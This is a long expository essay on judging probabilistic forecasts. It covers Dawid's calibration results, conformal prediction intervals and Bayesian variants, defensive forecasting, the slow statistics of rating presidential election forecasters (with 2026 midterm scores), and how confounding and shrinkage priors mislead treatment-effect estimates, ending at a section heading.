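Dawid considers a weather forecaster who makes a prediction each day, knowing everything that has happened so far. Suppose that each day the forecaster gives a 75% chance that the next day's maximum temperature in Denver will fall in some interval, such as 63 to 67°F. Each probability already takes the earlier days into account, including those when the intervals failed. According to the forecaster's own probabilities, the intervals therefore succeed like independent tosses of a coin that lands heads 75% of the time, and it is certain that 75% of them will succeed in the long run. Dawid's theorem extends this to any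 forecasts, and to any subset of days a critic picks, provided the critic decides whether to include each day before seeing its outcome.

No evidence can reduce this certainty. Suppose the forecaster also publishes a median every day, and 80 of the first 100 temperatures turn out higher than the median. By the forecaster's own probabilities, the chance of 80 or more is less than one in a billion. Even then, the forecaster can't coherently raise tomorrow's median. The forecaster already knew all 100 results when choosing it, so raising it would mean giving the same event two different probabilities on the same information. Dawid concludes that recalibrating forecasts of this kind is incoherent.

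Dawid found this hard to accept, because a coherent forecaster must give miscalibration a probability of zero, and no realistic forecaster is that sure of being calibrated. He proposed treating one's own probabilities as doctors treat a computer system for medical diagnosis, using them while they work and modifying or discarding them when they go wrong. He admitted that this is incoherent and might not improve forecasts. The statistician Joseph Kadane replied that coherence is a very mild requirement. For example, someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and no even-numbered day is coherent. Kadane added that nobody could work out in advance how they would respond to every possible future discovery, so real forecasters can only approximate the distribution in Dawid's theorem. If so, a bad record may show that the approximation was poor.

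For the clinic, the Bayesian assurance is only as reliable as the model. Dawid shows that the forecasts will be calibrated if the model contains the true process, the data can determine its parameters, and the prior doesn't rule out any of their values.

Dawid doubted that any prior could be calibrated whatever happened, but he did not rule it out. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, showed in one page that none can be. For any prior, he considered weather that depends on the chance of rain the prior gives for tomorrow. If the forecast is 50% or lower, the probability of rain is the forecast plus 50 percentage points. If the forecast is above 50%, the probability of rain is 100% minus the forecast. Rain then falls on 80% of the days with a 30% forecast and on 20% of the days with an 80% forecast, and no forecast matches the frequency of rain on the days it is given.

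This construction applies equally to frequentist forecasters because, as Dawid and Vovk pointed out, any fixed rule for issuing one-step-ahead probabilities defines a distribution over whole sequences. To get a guarantee, the forecaster has to assume something about the outcomes or randomize the forecasts.

### Nineteen past errors

Conformal prediction takes the first route, but its assumption is weak. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and Glenn Shafer set out the method in a 2005 book. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, describe a simple version called split conformal prediction. With 19 past errors and a target of 90%, the clinic would proceed as follows:

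1. Build any predictor on one group of patients.
2. Use it to predict the results of 19 other patients, and record how far off each prediction was, ignoring the direction.
3. Sort the 19 errors and take the 18th smallest. Suppose it is 9 points of blood pressure.
4. For each new patient, go 9 points either side of the prediction. If the predicted reduction is 12 points, the interval runs from 3 to 21.

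This works because of symmetry. If the new patient is no different in kind from the other 19, the new patient's error, which nobody knows yet, is equally likely to have any rank among the 20 errors, from smallest to largest. The interval contains the patient's result whenever that error is among the 18 smallest, and the chance of that is 18/20, or 90%.

For n past errors and a target coverage of 1 − α, the clinic uses the error whose rank, counting from the smallest, is (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. With ten past errors and a 90% target, using n instead of n + 1 would pick the ninth smallest. That error is at least as large as 90% of the past errors, but the chance that it is at least as large as the next one is only 9/11, or 82%. The formula picks the tenth smallest, which raises the chance to 10/11, or 91%. With eight past errors, the formula gives a rank of nine, which doesn't exist, and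 *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) then makes the interval infinitely wide. A finite 90% interval therefore needs at least nine past errors.

The only assumption is exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the 20 patients is equally probable. Random draws from one population satisfy it. The predictor doesn't have to be correct, or even good. If it forecast no change for every patient, the intervals would still contain 90% of the results but would be very wide.

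A Bayesian who thinks the order of the patients doesn't matter has to accept this guarantee, because it holds for every exchangeable distribution, including the Bayesian's own. But after seeing the 19 errors, the same Bayesian may think they were unusually small and give this particular interval less than a 90% chance of containing the outcome.

Nobody can tell from the forecasts alone whether an interval's coverage is guaranteed. A rival could guess the same interval, from 3 to 21, and get the same score as the clinic, but only the clinic would have had a reason to trust it in advance. That is a good reason to ask how someone made a forecast, although it doesn't favour Bayesians or frequentists.

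The 90% is also an average over the sets of past errors the clinic might have drawn, as *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* explains. *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) proves that the coverage obtained from one particular set follows a Beta distribution. For the 18th smallest of 19 errors this is Beta(18, 2), which has a mean of 90%, but the clinic has a 42% chance of drawing 19 patients whose errors lead to coverage below 90%, and an 8% chance of coverage below 80%. If it keeps using the same 9 points for years, its coverage will stay at whatever level that first draw produced. More data reduces this risk. According to *Conformal inference for cell type annotation with graph-structured constraints* (2024), 1,000 past cases give a 96% chance of coverage between 88% and 92%.

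### Conformal intervals from a Bayesian model

The predictor can be anything, including a Bayesian model, so the clinic could use the posterior predictive mean and follow the same four steps. These steps set some patients aside, which is wasteful when data are scarce. Wasserman's *Frasian Inference* (2011) describes a version that uses all the data both to fit the predictor and to calibrate the intervals. The title honours the statistician Don Fraser, who argued that users of Bayesian methods must study how often their claims come true.

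Wasserman's method tests each possible value of the next observation by adding it to the data, recalculating the posterior predictive distribution, and using that distribution to calculate how probable each observation is. If the added value is among the least probable 5%, the method leaves it out of the 95% region. The coverage guarantee holds for any prior, even if the model is wrong.

Wasserman illustrates this with two observations from a normal distribution with variance 1 and a prior that expects the mean to be near 0. If the true mean is 5, an ordinary 95% Bayesian interval contains the next observation only about 70% of the time. Wasserman's region is longer, but his printed formula wrongly omits the added value from the count, so the region contains the next observation only two times in three. A correct 95% region from two observations would have to include every number. *The Interplay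 Between Bayesian Inference and Conformal Prediction* (Deliu and Liseo, 2025) gives a version that counts the added value.

Refitting a Bayesian model for every candidate value of the outcome can take a very long time. *Conformal Bayesian Computation* (Fong and Holmes, 2021) avoids this by fitting the model once and drawing thousands of parameter sets from the posterior. For each candidate value, it reweights the parameter sets by the probability each one gives that value. This took less than a second in the paper's main experiment, compared with over 20 seconds for the original fit.

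That experiment used data on 442 people with diabetes. The goal was to use ten measurements, including blood test results, to predict how far the disease would progress. Fong and Holmes fitted a linear model to 70% of the patients, made 80% prediction intervals for the rest, and repeated this for 50 random splits. They tried two priors for the size of the model's errors, a reasonable one and one that strongly favored tiny errors. The table gives interval widths in standard deviations of the outcome.

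| Prior | Method | Coverage (target 80%) | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable | Bayesian | 80.6% | 1.84 |
| Reasonable | Conformal Bayesian | 80.8% | 1.87 |
| Too confident | Bayesian | 56.3% | 1.14 |
| Too confident | Conformal Bayesian | 80.9% | 1.87 |

With the bad prior, the conformal step restored coverage by making the intervals 64% wider. With the good prior it changed almost nothing, so using it as a safeguard had little downside. Fong and Holmes suggest comparing the intervals before and after the conformal step as an informal check on the model. Here the increase in width from 1.14 to 1.87 would have revealed the bad prior.

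The conformal intervals were equally wide under both priors, probably because the method uses only the model's ranking of the observations from most to least probable. A prior that makes the model overconfident about everyone hardly changes that ranking. The intervals would have been wider if the prior had distorted the predictions themselves.

Exact coverage isn't always an improvement. Fong and Holmes also classified 569 breast tumours as malignant or benign, again with a target of 80%. The Bayesian sets contained the correct class 99% of the time and usually contained only one class. The conformal sets contained the correct class 81% of the time, but their average size was 0.81 classes, so at least 19% of them were empty. The conformal method lowered coverage to the target by giving no answer for many patients, which is unhelpful for diagnosis.

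### What a good prior is still worth

The conformal step protects coverage from a bad prior, but the prior still affects the width of the intervals. Deliu and Liseo simulated 20 observations, each the number of successes in 20 trials with a 0.7 chance of success. With the Jeffreys prior, ordinary Bayesian 90% intervals did about as well as conformal ones. With strong priors that conflicted with the data, the Bayesian intervals fell below 90% coverage, while the conformal intervals stayed above it but became wider. The conformal intervals were narrowest when the prior's mean was close to 0.7.

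Deliu and Liseo also describe a result by Peter Hoff that holds for a broad class of models. Among methods that guarantee coverage, a conformal method that ranks observations by a version of the posterior predictive gives the smallest prediction regions on average, if the prior accurately reflects which situations are common. A frequentist who insists on guaranteed coverage therefore has a reason to use a prior, and a Bayesian with a good prior loses little by adding the guarantee.

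If a drug works well for some patients and not at all for others, the forecast has two peaks, and a single prediction interval has to include the improbable values between them. Wu, Lohmanova and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Conformal Prediction via Decision-Theoretic Threshold Selection*, allow the prediction region to have separate pieces. In a test with two-peaked forecasts, the region's average size fell from 4.82 to 2.07, and it still met their coverage requirement.

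According to Fong and Holmes, a Bayesian interval describes the next outcome given the data in hand, while the conformal guarantee describes how the method would perform over many datasets. They find the Bayesian statement more persuasive when an expert uses a carefully chosen prior, and prefer the conformal one when the model is doubtful. They recommend reporting both.

### Patients outside the average

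The conformal guarantee is also an average over patients, known as marginal coverage. Barber and colleagues warn that a doctor's intervals could be right for 95% of patients overall but for none under 25. If 5% of the clinic's patients were under 25 and all of their intervals failed, the clinic would still meet its 90% target if about 94.7% of the other intervals succeeded.

Patients would prefer conditional coverage, which means a 90% chance that the interval contains the outcome for someone with their age, history and symptoms. Barber and colleagues cite proofs by Vovk and by Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman that no useful method can guarantee this without further assumptions. If characteristics such as weight vary continuously, no earlier patient is exactly like the new one, and the data can't rule out that people exactly like the new patient respond differently. A method that allowed for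 every such possibility would need intervals of infinite average length for almost everyone.

A weaker aim is to guarantee coverage for every group that makes up at least a tenth of patients. One crude solution is to make the intervals much wider, for example by using 99.5% intervals when the target is 95%. At most 0.5% of patients are then outside their intervals, so even if they all belong to the same tenth of the population, that group's failure rate is at most 5%. Barber and colleagues proved that no method that works for every distribution can do essentially better.

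The clinic can do much better for a few groups that it chooses in advance if it calculates each group's interval from that group's own errors. Fong and Holmes tested this on five simulated groups with ten training cases each, again aiming for 80% coverage. Their Bayesian model wrongly assumed that the noise was equally large in every group.

| Group | True noise (standard deviation) | Bayesian coverage | Bayesian width | Conformal coverage | Conformal width |
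|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.24 | 82.6% | 3.65 | 78.6% | 4.01 |
| 2 | 2.30 | 52.2% | 3.61 | 81.2% | 7.27 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 97.4% | 3.59 | 82.4% | 2.28 |
| 4 | 0.28 | 100% | 3.57 | 83.6% | 1.23 |
| 5 | 1.11 | 82.6% | 3.61 | 79.6% | 3.47 |
| All | | 83.0% | 3.61 | 81.1% | 3.65 |

The methods differed little in the last row, where the Bayesian intervals were slightly narrower and had slightly higher coverage. But the Bayesian intervals missed the outcome almost half the time in group 2 and were about three times wider than necessary in group 4. Calculating intervals separately for each group fixed both problems, but this requires identifying the groups and having past errors for each one.

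A good model still matters. *Conformal Prediction Assessment* (2026) shows that if the model is wrong, coverage for particular kinds of patients can stay far from the target even with unlimited data. Suppose half of all patients have results that vary three times as much as the other half's, and a clinic uses one interval width for everyone. Intervals that cover 90% of results overall then contain nearly 100% of the steady patients' results but only 80% of the variable patients' results.

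The guarantee does not hold if the new cases are not exchangeable with the old ones, for example if the clinic starts treating sicker patients or if forecasters use errors from the quiet weeks of an epidemic to set intervals for its peak. If errors follow a bell curve and their typical size doubles, a 90% interval contains only 59% of the results. The user cannot see this drop from the calculation, because all the errors it uses come from before the change.

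### Calibration by bookkeeping

Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed in 1998 that a forecaster who adds some randomness can become calibrated on any sequence of outcomes, even without assuming exchangeability. Vovk, Akimichi Takemura and Shafer later developed defensive forecasting, a general approach in which each forecast corrects for past errors. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) introduces the approach with a simple case.

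Suppose a forecaster predicts whether a basketball player will make each free throw, and wants the average forecast to match the share of successful shots. They keep a running total of outcomes (1 for a success, 0 for a miss) minus forecasts. If the total is above zero, they forecast 100% for the next shot, and otherwise 0%. After the first shot, this rule simply repeats the last outcome. After T shots, the average forecast is within 1/T of the success rate, whatever the player does. But if the player alternates between success and failure, starting with a success, every forecast is completely wrong and the Brier score is 1, the worst possible, even though the average forecast is almost exactly right.

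Calibration is stricter, since the frequencies have to match at each level of forecast. Perdomo and Recht use the same idea to achieve it. For any probability p, they add up the past errors (outcome minus forecast), giving more weight to forecasts close to p. If it rained more often than forecast when the forecasts were low and less often when they were high, the weighted sum is zero at some value in between, and that value becomes the next forecast. If there is no such value, the forecast is 0% or 100%.

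The forecaster then rounds the forecast at random. With steps of 5 percentage points, a forecast of 89% becomes 90% with probability 0.8 and 85% with probability 0.2. This randomness gets around Oakes's theorem. Suppose an opponent controls the weather and makes it rain whenever the forecast is 50% or lower, and never otherwise. Any predictable forecaster will be wrong by at least 50 points every day. But if the forecaster tosses a coin each day to choose between 50% and 51%, and the opponent has to act before the coin lands, the 50% days and the 51% days are random samples of the same weather. Rain is then about equally common on both, and the forecaster only needs to keep moving the pair of numbers towards the observed frequency. However, according to *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024), the added noise increases the prediction error.

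Intervals are even easier to manipulate. A forecaster who must publish a 90% upper limit for each day's temperature can publish infinity on nine days out of ten and minus infinity on the tenth. Exactly 90% of the temperatures will be below the limit, even though the forecaster used no temperature data. Perdomo and Recht obtain essentially this rule by applying defensive forecasting to coverage, and comment that it has nothing to do with measuring uncertainty. The weighted interval score used for epidemics would give the rule a poor score, because it penalises width as well as misses.

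A calibrated record is weak evidence that a forecaster knows anything about the future, because a forecaster can produce one by adjusting forecasts to correct past errors. Poor calibration is much stronger evidence against a forecaster, because avoiding it takes no special knowledge. In *On Individual Risk* (2014), Dawid treats calibration as a minimal sanity check, which even a forecaster who said "30%" every morning would pass if the event happened on 30% of days.

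## Presidential elections, where outcomes are too few to judge

A weather forecaster builds up a record within months, but a US presidential election forecaster gets one new outcome every four years. Naming the winner is pure prediction, so the first premise of the black-box argument holds. The third premise requires many held-out outcomes, and there are hardly any. Only about 20 past elections have enough polling to build and test a model, according to 538 (2024), the election site formerly called FiveThirtyEight.

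### Inside the forecasts

The main forecasts start from the same polls. They differ mostly in how far they expect the result to be from those polls.

Anyone who reads a plain poll average as a forecast assumes that opinion will not change before the election and that the polls are right, as Andrew Gelman, who worked on The Economist's forecasts, explains in *Polling averages and political forecasts* (2024). In *What's gonna happen between now and November 5?* (2024), he notes that the polls moved about 9 points in the last 70 days of the 1976 campaign and about 3 points in the same period of 1988. In late August 2024, when he wrote, Kamala Harris had about 51.5% of the two-party vote in the polls. If the result were sure to match the polls, she was certain to win the popular vote. If it could differ from them by a bell-curve error with a standard deviation of 2 points, her chance was 77%,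 and with a standard deviation of 4 points it was 65%.

The forecasting models handle this uncertainty in different ways:

- The Economist's 2020 model was fully Bayesian. Heidemanns, Gelman and Morris (2020), in *An Updated Dynamic Bayesian Forecasting Model for the 2020 Election*, describe how it shrank the polls towards a forecast based on income growth, presidential approval and incumbency, which forecasters call the fundamentals. It also modelled how opinion drifts during a campaign and allowed for polling errors that come from something other than chance.
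- FiveThirtyEight's 2020 model, by its founder Nate Silver, simulated complete election maps, with errors that tended to go the same way in different states. A candidate's chance of winning was the share of maps in which that candidate won.
- 538's 2024 model, built after Silver had left, ran a fundamentals forecast and a polls forecast separately and mixed their simulations. The polls had a weight of 65% at 200 days before the election, 81% at 69 days and 98.5% on the day itself.

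In 2020 FiveThirtyEight's final forecast gave Joe Biden an 89% chance of winning. FiveThirtyEight and The Economist both expected Biden to win about 54% of the two-party vote, and he won 52.3%. In 2024 the forecasts were close to 50–50, and the polls were again off by about 2 points, according to *No, an election forecast that's 50-50 is not giving up* (2025). A forecast of exactly 50% gets a log score of 0.693 whoever wins, so the 2024 result could hardly distinguish between the forecasters.

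FiveThirtyEight also used different models by different people for its 2020 and 2024 forecasts, so a record under one name may belong to several predictors. G. Elliott Morris, who helped build The Economist's 2020 model, ran 538's forecasts in 2024. He writes on FiftyPlusOne, the site he runs now, that he has had to build a new model each time he left an employer.

### About 350 elections

Suppose the favourite's true chance is 0.7 in every election, and two forecasters say 0.7 and 0.6. When the favourite wins, the first forecaster's log score is better by ln(0.7/0.6), or 0.154. When the favourite loses, it is worse by ln(0.4/0.3), or 0.288. The first forecaster's average gain per election is:

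0.7 × 0.154 − 0.3 × 0.288 = 0.0216

The standard deviation of the gain is (0.154 + 0.288) × √(0.7 × 0.3), or about 0.20, which is more than nine times the average. After n elections, the expected lead is 0.0216n and its standard error is 0.20√n. The expected lead reaches two standard errors after about 350 elections, or 1,400 years. Even then, the better forecaster has only about an even chance of leading by that much. After ten elections, the better forecaster has a 65% chance of being ahead.

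### Decades, centuries or millennia

Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024) made similar calculations for several comparisons in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, asking how long it would take for the better forecaster to have a 95% chance of holding the better record.

Their easiest test compares a forecaster with a pundit who picks the winner by tossing a coin, and scores both by the number of elections they call correctly. A forecaster who is right 95% of the time needs 6 elections, or 24 years, to pass. One who is right 75% of the time, as FiveThirtyEight had been over the previous four elections, needs 96 years, and one who is right 55% of the time needs 2,236 years.

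They then fixed the favourite's true chance at 0.89, FiveThirtyEight's figure for Biden, and compared an ideal forecaster who always says 0.89 with rivals who always say less. Under the Brier score, the ideal forecaster needs 28 years to pass the test against a rival who says 0.5, 204 years against one who says 0.75 and 2,588 years against one who says 0.85.

Grimmer and colleagues report identical results for absolute error, but this can't be right, because absolute error favours exaggerated forecasts. In this set-up, the forecaster who gives the favourite the higher probability has the lower absolute error whenever the favourite wins more than half the elections. A forecast of 0.89 would therefore pass the test against one of 0.85 after three elections. The published figures fit the Brier score, and the conclusion depends on using it.

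In a further test that included state results, Grimmer and colleagues treated FiveThirtyEight's 2020 model as the truth and drew 1,000 elections from it in each of 40,000 simulations. They measured how long it would take to distinguish FiveThirtyEight's forecast, which was ideal by construction, from four others.

| Rival forecast | Years needed, Brier score on states | Years needed, squared error on electoral votes |
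|---|---|---|
| The Economist | 84 | 1,208 |
| The Cycle (Rachel Bitecofer's model) | 68 | 2,116 |
| PredictIt (a betting market) | 88 | 132 |
| FiveThirtyEight's old 2016 forecast | 56 | 116 |

The simulation assumes that FiveThirtyEight was better than The Economist, so its result does not show this. The simulation also keeps political conditions fixed for 4,000 years, so Grimmer and colleagues expect the real waiting times to be longer.

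State results help less than their number suggests because a forecaster who is wrong about Wisconsin is often wrong about Michigan in the same way. Let σ² be the variance of a single call (1 if right, 0 if wrong), and let ρ be the correlation between calls in different states in the same year. After T elections with N states each:

variance of measured accuracy = σ²(1 − ρ)/(NT) + σ²ρ/T

Adding states shrinks only the first term. If ρ is 0.2, the contests in the 50 states and the District of Columbia carry as much information as 4.6 independent ones, and an unlimited number of states would carry only as much as five.

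### Margins, markets and other races

Gelman accepts that scores can't rank reasonable forecasts. But in *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?* (2024) he argues that Grimmer and colleagues overstate their case when they compare forecasters with a coin flip, because they count only who won, and forecasters also predict the margin. In 1984 Ronald Reagan won about 59% of the two-party vote. A forecast of 50%, with a standard deviation of 2 points, would have missed by more than four standard deviations, so that one election would have been strong evidence against it.

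Grimmer and colleagues replied that a forecaster who picks the winner 85% of the time would still need 48 years to show that they do better than a coin flip. Gelman answered that this again ignores the vote margins.

Margins help less when the forecasts are similar. If we ignore the Electoral College and assume that both forecasters in the earlier example expect a bell-curve error in the vote share with a standard deviation of 2 points, chances of 0.7 and 0.6 correspond to expected shares of 51.05% and 50.51%. If the first forecaster is right, scoring the vote share by the log of its forecast probability density gives a lead of two standard errors after about 220 elections, or almost 900 years, compared with 350 elections when scoring only who wins.

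Morris objected to the coin as a benchmark, since everyone knows that Wyoming will vote Republican and Connecticut Democratic. Someone who tossed a coin for such states would lose far more on them than they gained in the close ones. He suggested replacing the coin with a smarter pundit, who starts from how each state voted last time and adds some noise. Beating this pundit would be more impressive but would take longer.

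The economist Rajiv Sethi pointed to a test that uses prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if a candidate wins. Each model gets a virtual trader with a budget, who buys and sells as the forecast and the market price change. The model whose trader makes more money is judged more accurate. The trader is similar to Dawid and Vovk's gambler, but bets against a market. It can trade every day, but the profit on any contract held until election day still depends on one result.

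Other races have many more outcomes. According to Harvard's *Researchers come up with a better way to forecast election results* (2023), the political scientist Gary King and two co-authors tested a model on more than 10,000 congressional races over six decades. In *ElectIt*, Ebanks, Katz and King used it to forecast every House and Senate seat in 2026. They calibrated its uncertainty on past elections, checking each one with forecasts made one election ahead. A record like this can show that a method is generally overconfident. Grimmer and colleagues doubt that it can show who forecasts presidential elections best, since those differ from congressional ones in the quality of the polling, how well known the candidates are and much else that a model has to get right.

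### Scores from the 2026 midterms

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election* (Morris, 2026), published two days after the vote, gives Brier scores for Morris's own and other forecasts of who would control each chamber.

| Forecaster | Chance of Democratic House | Brier score, House | Chance of Democratic Senate | Brier score, Senate |
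|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiftyPlusOne | 98% | 0.0003 | 79% | 0.043 |
| Silver Bulletin (Nate Silver's site) | 96% | 0.0016 | 82% | 0.032 |
| Polymarket (betting market) | 94.5% | 0.003 | 76% | 0.056 |
| Kalshi (betting market) | 94% | 0.004 | 75.5% | 0.060 |

With one outcome, the Brier score is the square of the probability given to the loser, so each column ranks the forecasters by their confidence in the Democrats. A forecaster who had given the Democrats 100% in both chambers would have come first. Morris himself notes that very small differences in modelling could have put any of these forecasters on top. He also reports that FiftyPlusOne beat Kalshi in both chambers on all 95 days from August 1 to the election. But those were 95 days of forecasts of the same two results, and any forecaster who gave the Democrats a higher probability than Kalshi did every day would have had the same streak.

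Scores for individual races are better evidence than the chamber scores because they rest on more outcomes. Morris (2026), in *The New York Times finds FiftyPlusOne was the most accurate forecaster*, reports that his site came first over the whole cycle when the newspaper graded the race forecasts, although the markets did better in the final days. Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026) quotes the newspaper's finding that the markets did no better than the forecasts for most of the campaign. Even so, a national swing moves hundreds of races together, so a forecaster who was too optimistic about the Democrats could look skilful in many of them. FiftyPlusOne describes its model as Bayesian. It did better than Silver Bulletin for the House and worse for the Senate, so we can't learn anything useful about Bayesian methods from the comparison.

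### Better models with almost the same score

Even with many outcomes, an improvement that matters can barely change a score. Gelman and Wei Wang used each respondent's income and state to model answers to 71 survey questions. One version treated all states alike, another estimated each state separately, and a third shrank the state estimates towards one another. Gelman recounts in *3 reasons why you can't always use predictive performance* that the third version had the best cross-validated log score but barely beat the one that treated all states alike.

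Gelman and Wang explain why with a state where 40% of people would answer yes. The best possible forecast of a single answer has an expected log score of 0.6730. An estimate of 41% gets 0.6732, an estimate of 38% gets 0.6739, and an estimate of 44% gets 0.6763. (The blog post accidentally swaps the last two scores.) The differences are tiny because one person's answer gives very little information about a percentage. A survey would need about 1,500 people from that state for the 41% estimate to beat the 44% estimate by two standard errors, and about 37,000 for it to beat the 38% estimate by as much. Yet differences of a few percentage points matter in politics. Mitt Romney won 38% of the two-party vote in Massachusetts in 2012, 41% in New Jersey and 44% in Oregon.

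The choice of score can also hide improvements. Many people score forecasts by the share of correct yes-or-no calls. If a model raises someone's estimated risk of a rare disease from one in a million to one in a thousand, that share doesn't change because the call is still "no". Similarly, a forecaster who gives the winner of a state 51% gets as much credit as one who gives 95%.

Gelman also warns that a dataset is only a stand-in for the cases people care about. Cross-validation on one year's surveys measures how well a model predicts other answers from those surveys, not how well it would do four years later, when the candidates, the issues and the people willing to answer pollsters have changed.

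In the survey example, Gelman recommends comparing the models' estimates for whole states instead of for single voters. When a reader asked what to use in general if not predictive performance, he said he had no general answer.

### Choosing without scores

Scores can still rule out bad forecasts. On the morning of the 2016 election, FiveThirtyEight gave Hillary Clinton a 72% chance, the *New York Times* 91%, the *Huffington Post* 98% and the Princeton Election Consortium 99%, according to *Rethinking probabilistic prediction in the wake of the 2016 U.S. presidential election* (2017). Her defeat was 28 times as probable under FiveThirtyEight's forecast as under Princeton's. That one result was strong evidence against 99%, but it was not enough to choose between 72% and 60%. Gelman argues that the problem with the most extreme forecasts was visible before the election, because they allowed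 too little for polling errors that do not shrink with larger samples. Statisticians had been studying such errors for decades.

Checking a model's assumptions can also reveal faults that no result would. In July 2024, when Biden was still running, polls in Pennsylvania had Donald Trump ahead by 3.9 points, and the fundamentals had Biden ahead by 1. According to 538, weighting the two by their precision would have given the polls 74% of the weight and Trump a lead of 2.6 points, but its model gave him a lead of 0.3 points. The model estimated all the states together, and the assumed links between them had pulled the forecast towards the fundamentals much more than 538 intended. Biden then withdrew, so nobody could score that forecast against a result. The model had passed its tests on past elections, and 538 found the fault by looking at how it combined its sources.

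The replacement model was less Bayesian because it mixed two separate sets of simulations instead of using the polls to update the fundamentals forecast directly. 538 conceded that an academic Bayesian would not build a model this way, but the mixing let readers see exactly how much weight each source had.

Another check uses the forecasts alone. In *Grappling with uncertainty in forecasting the 2024 U.S. presidential election* (2024), Gelman notes that a forecaster's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities they expect to give later. If they expect it to rise, they should raise it now. A candidate with a 90% chance should therefore have at most a one-in-nine chance of ever dropping to 10%. If the chance of that drop were higher, the average would be below 90% even if the candidate were certain to win in every other case. A forecaster whose probabilities often swing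 that far is overreacting to the news.

Testing a model on past elections is useful, but it makes the model look more accurate than it is. 538 ran its new model on the elections from 2000 to 2020 and got a Brier score of 0.033 for the state results, against 0.25 for random guessing. Candidates given a 70% chance in a state won 74% of the time, and those given 30% won 22% of the time. But there were only six elections, most states were easy to call, and the modellers already knew the results, an advantage that 538 acknowledged.

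That leaves the prior, which in these models is mainly the fundamentals forecast. Its record doesn't settle whether to trust it. Grimmer and colleagues compared the average fundamentals forecast with the final poll-based forecasts by their error in the two-party vote share. The poll-based forecasts did better in 2008 and 2012, and the fundamentals did better in 2016 and 2020. Over all four elections the average errors were 1.0 points for the fundamentals and 0.9 for the poll-based forecasts. A reader has to judge whether economic growth and incumbency should still predict votes now that fewer voters switch parties, and whether the model allows enough for being wrong about that. This judgment matters most early in the campaign, because the fundamentals count for more then. In 538's model they had 35% of the weight 200 days before the election and 1.5% on election day, so someone who distrusts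 them has much more reason to discount an April forecast than a November one.

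## Estimating the effect of a treatment

Election forecasters have too few outcomes to learn from. A clinic can have thousands and still draw the wrong conclusion about its treatments, because its records show how patients fared on the doses they received, not how the same patients would have fared on other doses. The black-box argument covers only forecasts of outcomes that someone will later observe, and at first sight a drug's effect is not such an outcome.

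### A useless drug that predicts recovery

Suppose X measures a patient's health before treatment and has variance 1. Doctors give larger doses of a drug to healthier patients, who tolerate it better, so the dose D equals X plus noise with variance 0.01. The drug has no effect, so the outcome Y, the patient's health a year later, equals X plus noise with variance 1.

An analyst who has only the doses and outcomes fits a straight line. Its slope is the covariance of dose and outcome divided by the variance of the dose, which is 1/1.01, or 0.99. Each extra unit of the drug seems to add 0.99 to a patient's later health. The line's average squared error on new patients is 1.01. An analyst who forecasts from X gets 1.00, the lowest possible. The dose predicts so well because it almost exactly matches the patient's health when the doctor prescribed it.

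Held-out patients from the same clinic barely distinguish the two models. The better model's expected lead is 0.0099 per patient, with a standard deviation of about 0.2, so the expected lead reaches two standard errors only after about 1,600 patients. With 100 patients, the better model is ahead only 69% of the time.

If researchers assign the doses at random, with the same spread as before, the forecast from X still has an error of 1.00, but the forecast from the dose has an error of 2.99. Sixteen patients are then enough to put the forecast from X ahead by two standard errors.

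The same happens to any forecast that attributes part of health's effect to the dose. The forecast b × D + (1 − b) × X has a squared error of 1 + 0.01b² in the clinic and 1 + 2.01b² in the experiment.

| Effect attributed to each unit of dose (b) | Squared error, clinic patients | Squared error, random doses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.0025 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 1.01 | 3.01 |

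Neither Bayesian nor frequentist methods protect an analyst from this. With 10,000 patients and no measure of health, least squares gives a slope of about 0.99, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.97 to 1.01. A Bayesian with a flat prior gets the same interval. More patients would narrow both intervals around 0.99, which is the right slope for forecasting the outcome of these doctors' next patient but not for deciding how much of the drug to prescribe.

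### How shrinkage lets the confounder back in

Health is a confounder here, meaning it influences both the treatment and the outcome. The standard remedy is to measure the confounders and include them in the regression. But a clinic may record hundreds of characteristics, and with so many coefficients to estimate, analysts shrink them, as the baseball forecasters shrank batting averages. Shrinking the coefficients improves forecasts but can bring the confounding back.

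Suppose the analyst has 100 patients and includes both D and X. Least squares is right on average but very imprecise, with a standard error of 1, because patients in equal health received almost equal doses. The analyst therefore adds a ridge penalty of λ = 1 to the coefficient on X, but leaves the coefficient on the dose unpenalized because it is the quantity of interest. The penalty shrinks the coefficient on health, so the regression attributes half of health's effect to the dose, and the average estimate of the dose's effect is 0.5.

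With one confounder, the penalty is worthwhile because it reduces the typical error of the estimate from 1.0 to 0.71. A Bayesian whose prior matches the penalty reports a 95% interval that contains the true effect, zero, about 96% of the time. Problems arise when there are many confounders whose biases are all in the same direction.

*In Nonparametric and High-Dimensional Models, Bayesian Ignorability is an Informative Prior* (Linero, 2021) explains why a prior makes this worse. Suppose there are 100 independent measures of health, and each one raises both the dose and the outcome by 0.1 per unit. Together they contribute 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 to the covariance between dose and outcome. A typical shrinkage prior treats each measure's link with the dose as independent of its link with the outcome. If every link is equally likely to be +0.1 or −0.1, the contributions mostly cancel, and their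 total has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of only 0.1. Under this prior, the actual confounding is ten standard deviations from the mean.

With 10,000 measures and links of 0.01, the total could still be 1, but its prior standard deviation falls to 0.01. So recording more characteristics makes the analyst more confident that there is no confounding, although nothing about the clinic has changed. Linero calls such a prior dogmatic. DiTraglia and Liu (2025), in *Bayesian Double Machine Learning for Causal Inference*, add that anyone who really believed it would have no reason to adjust for the measures.

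### Bayesian trees and a heart drug

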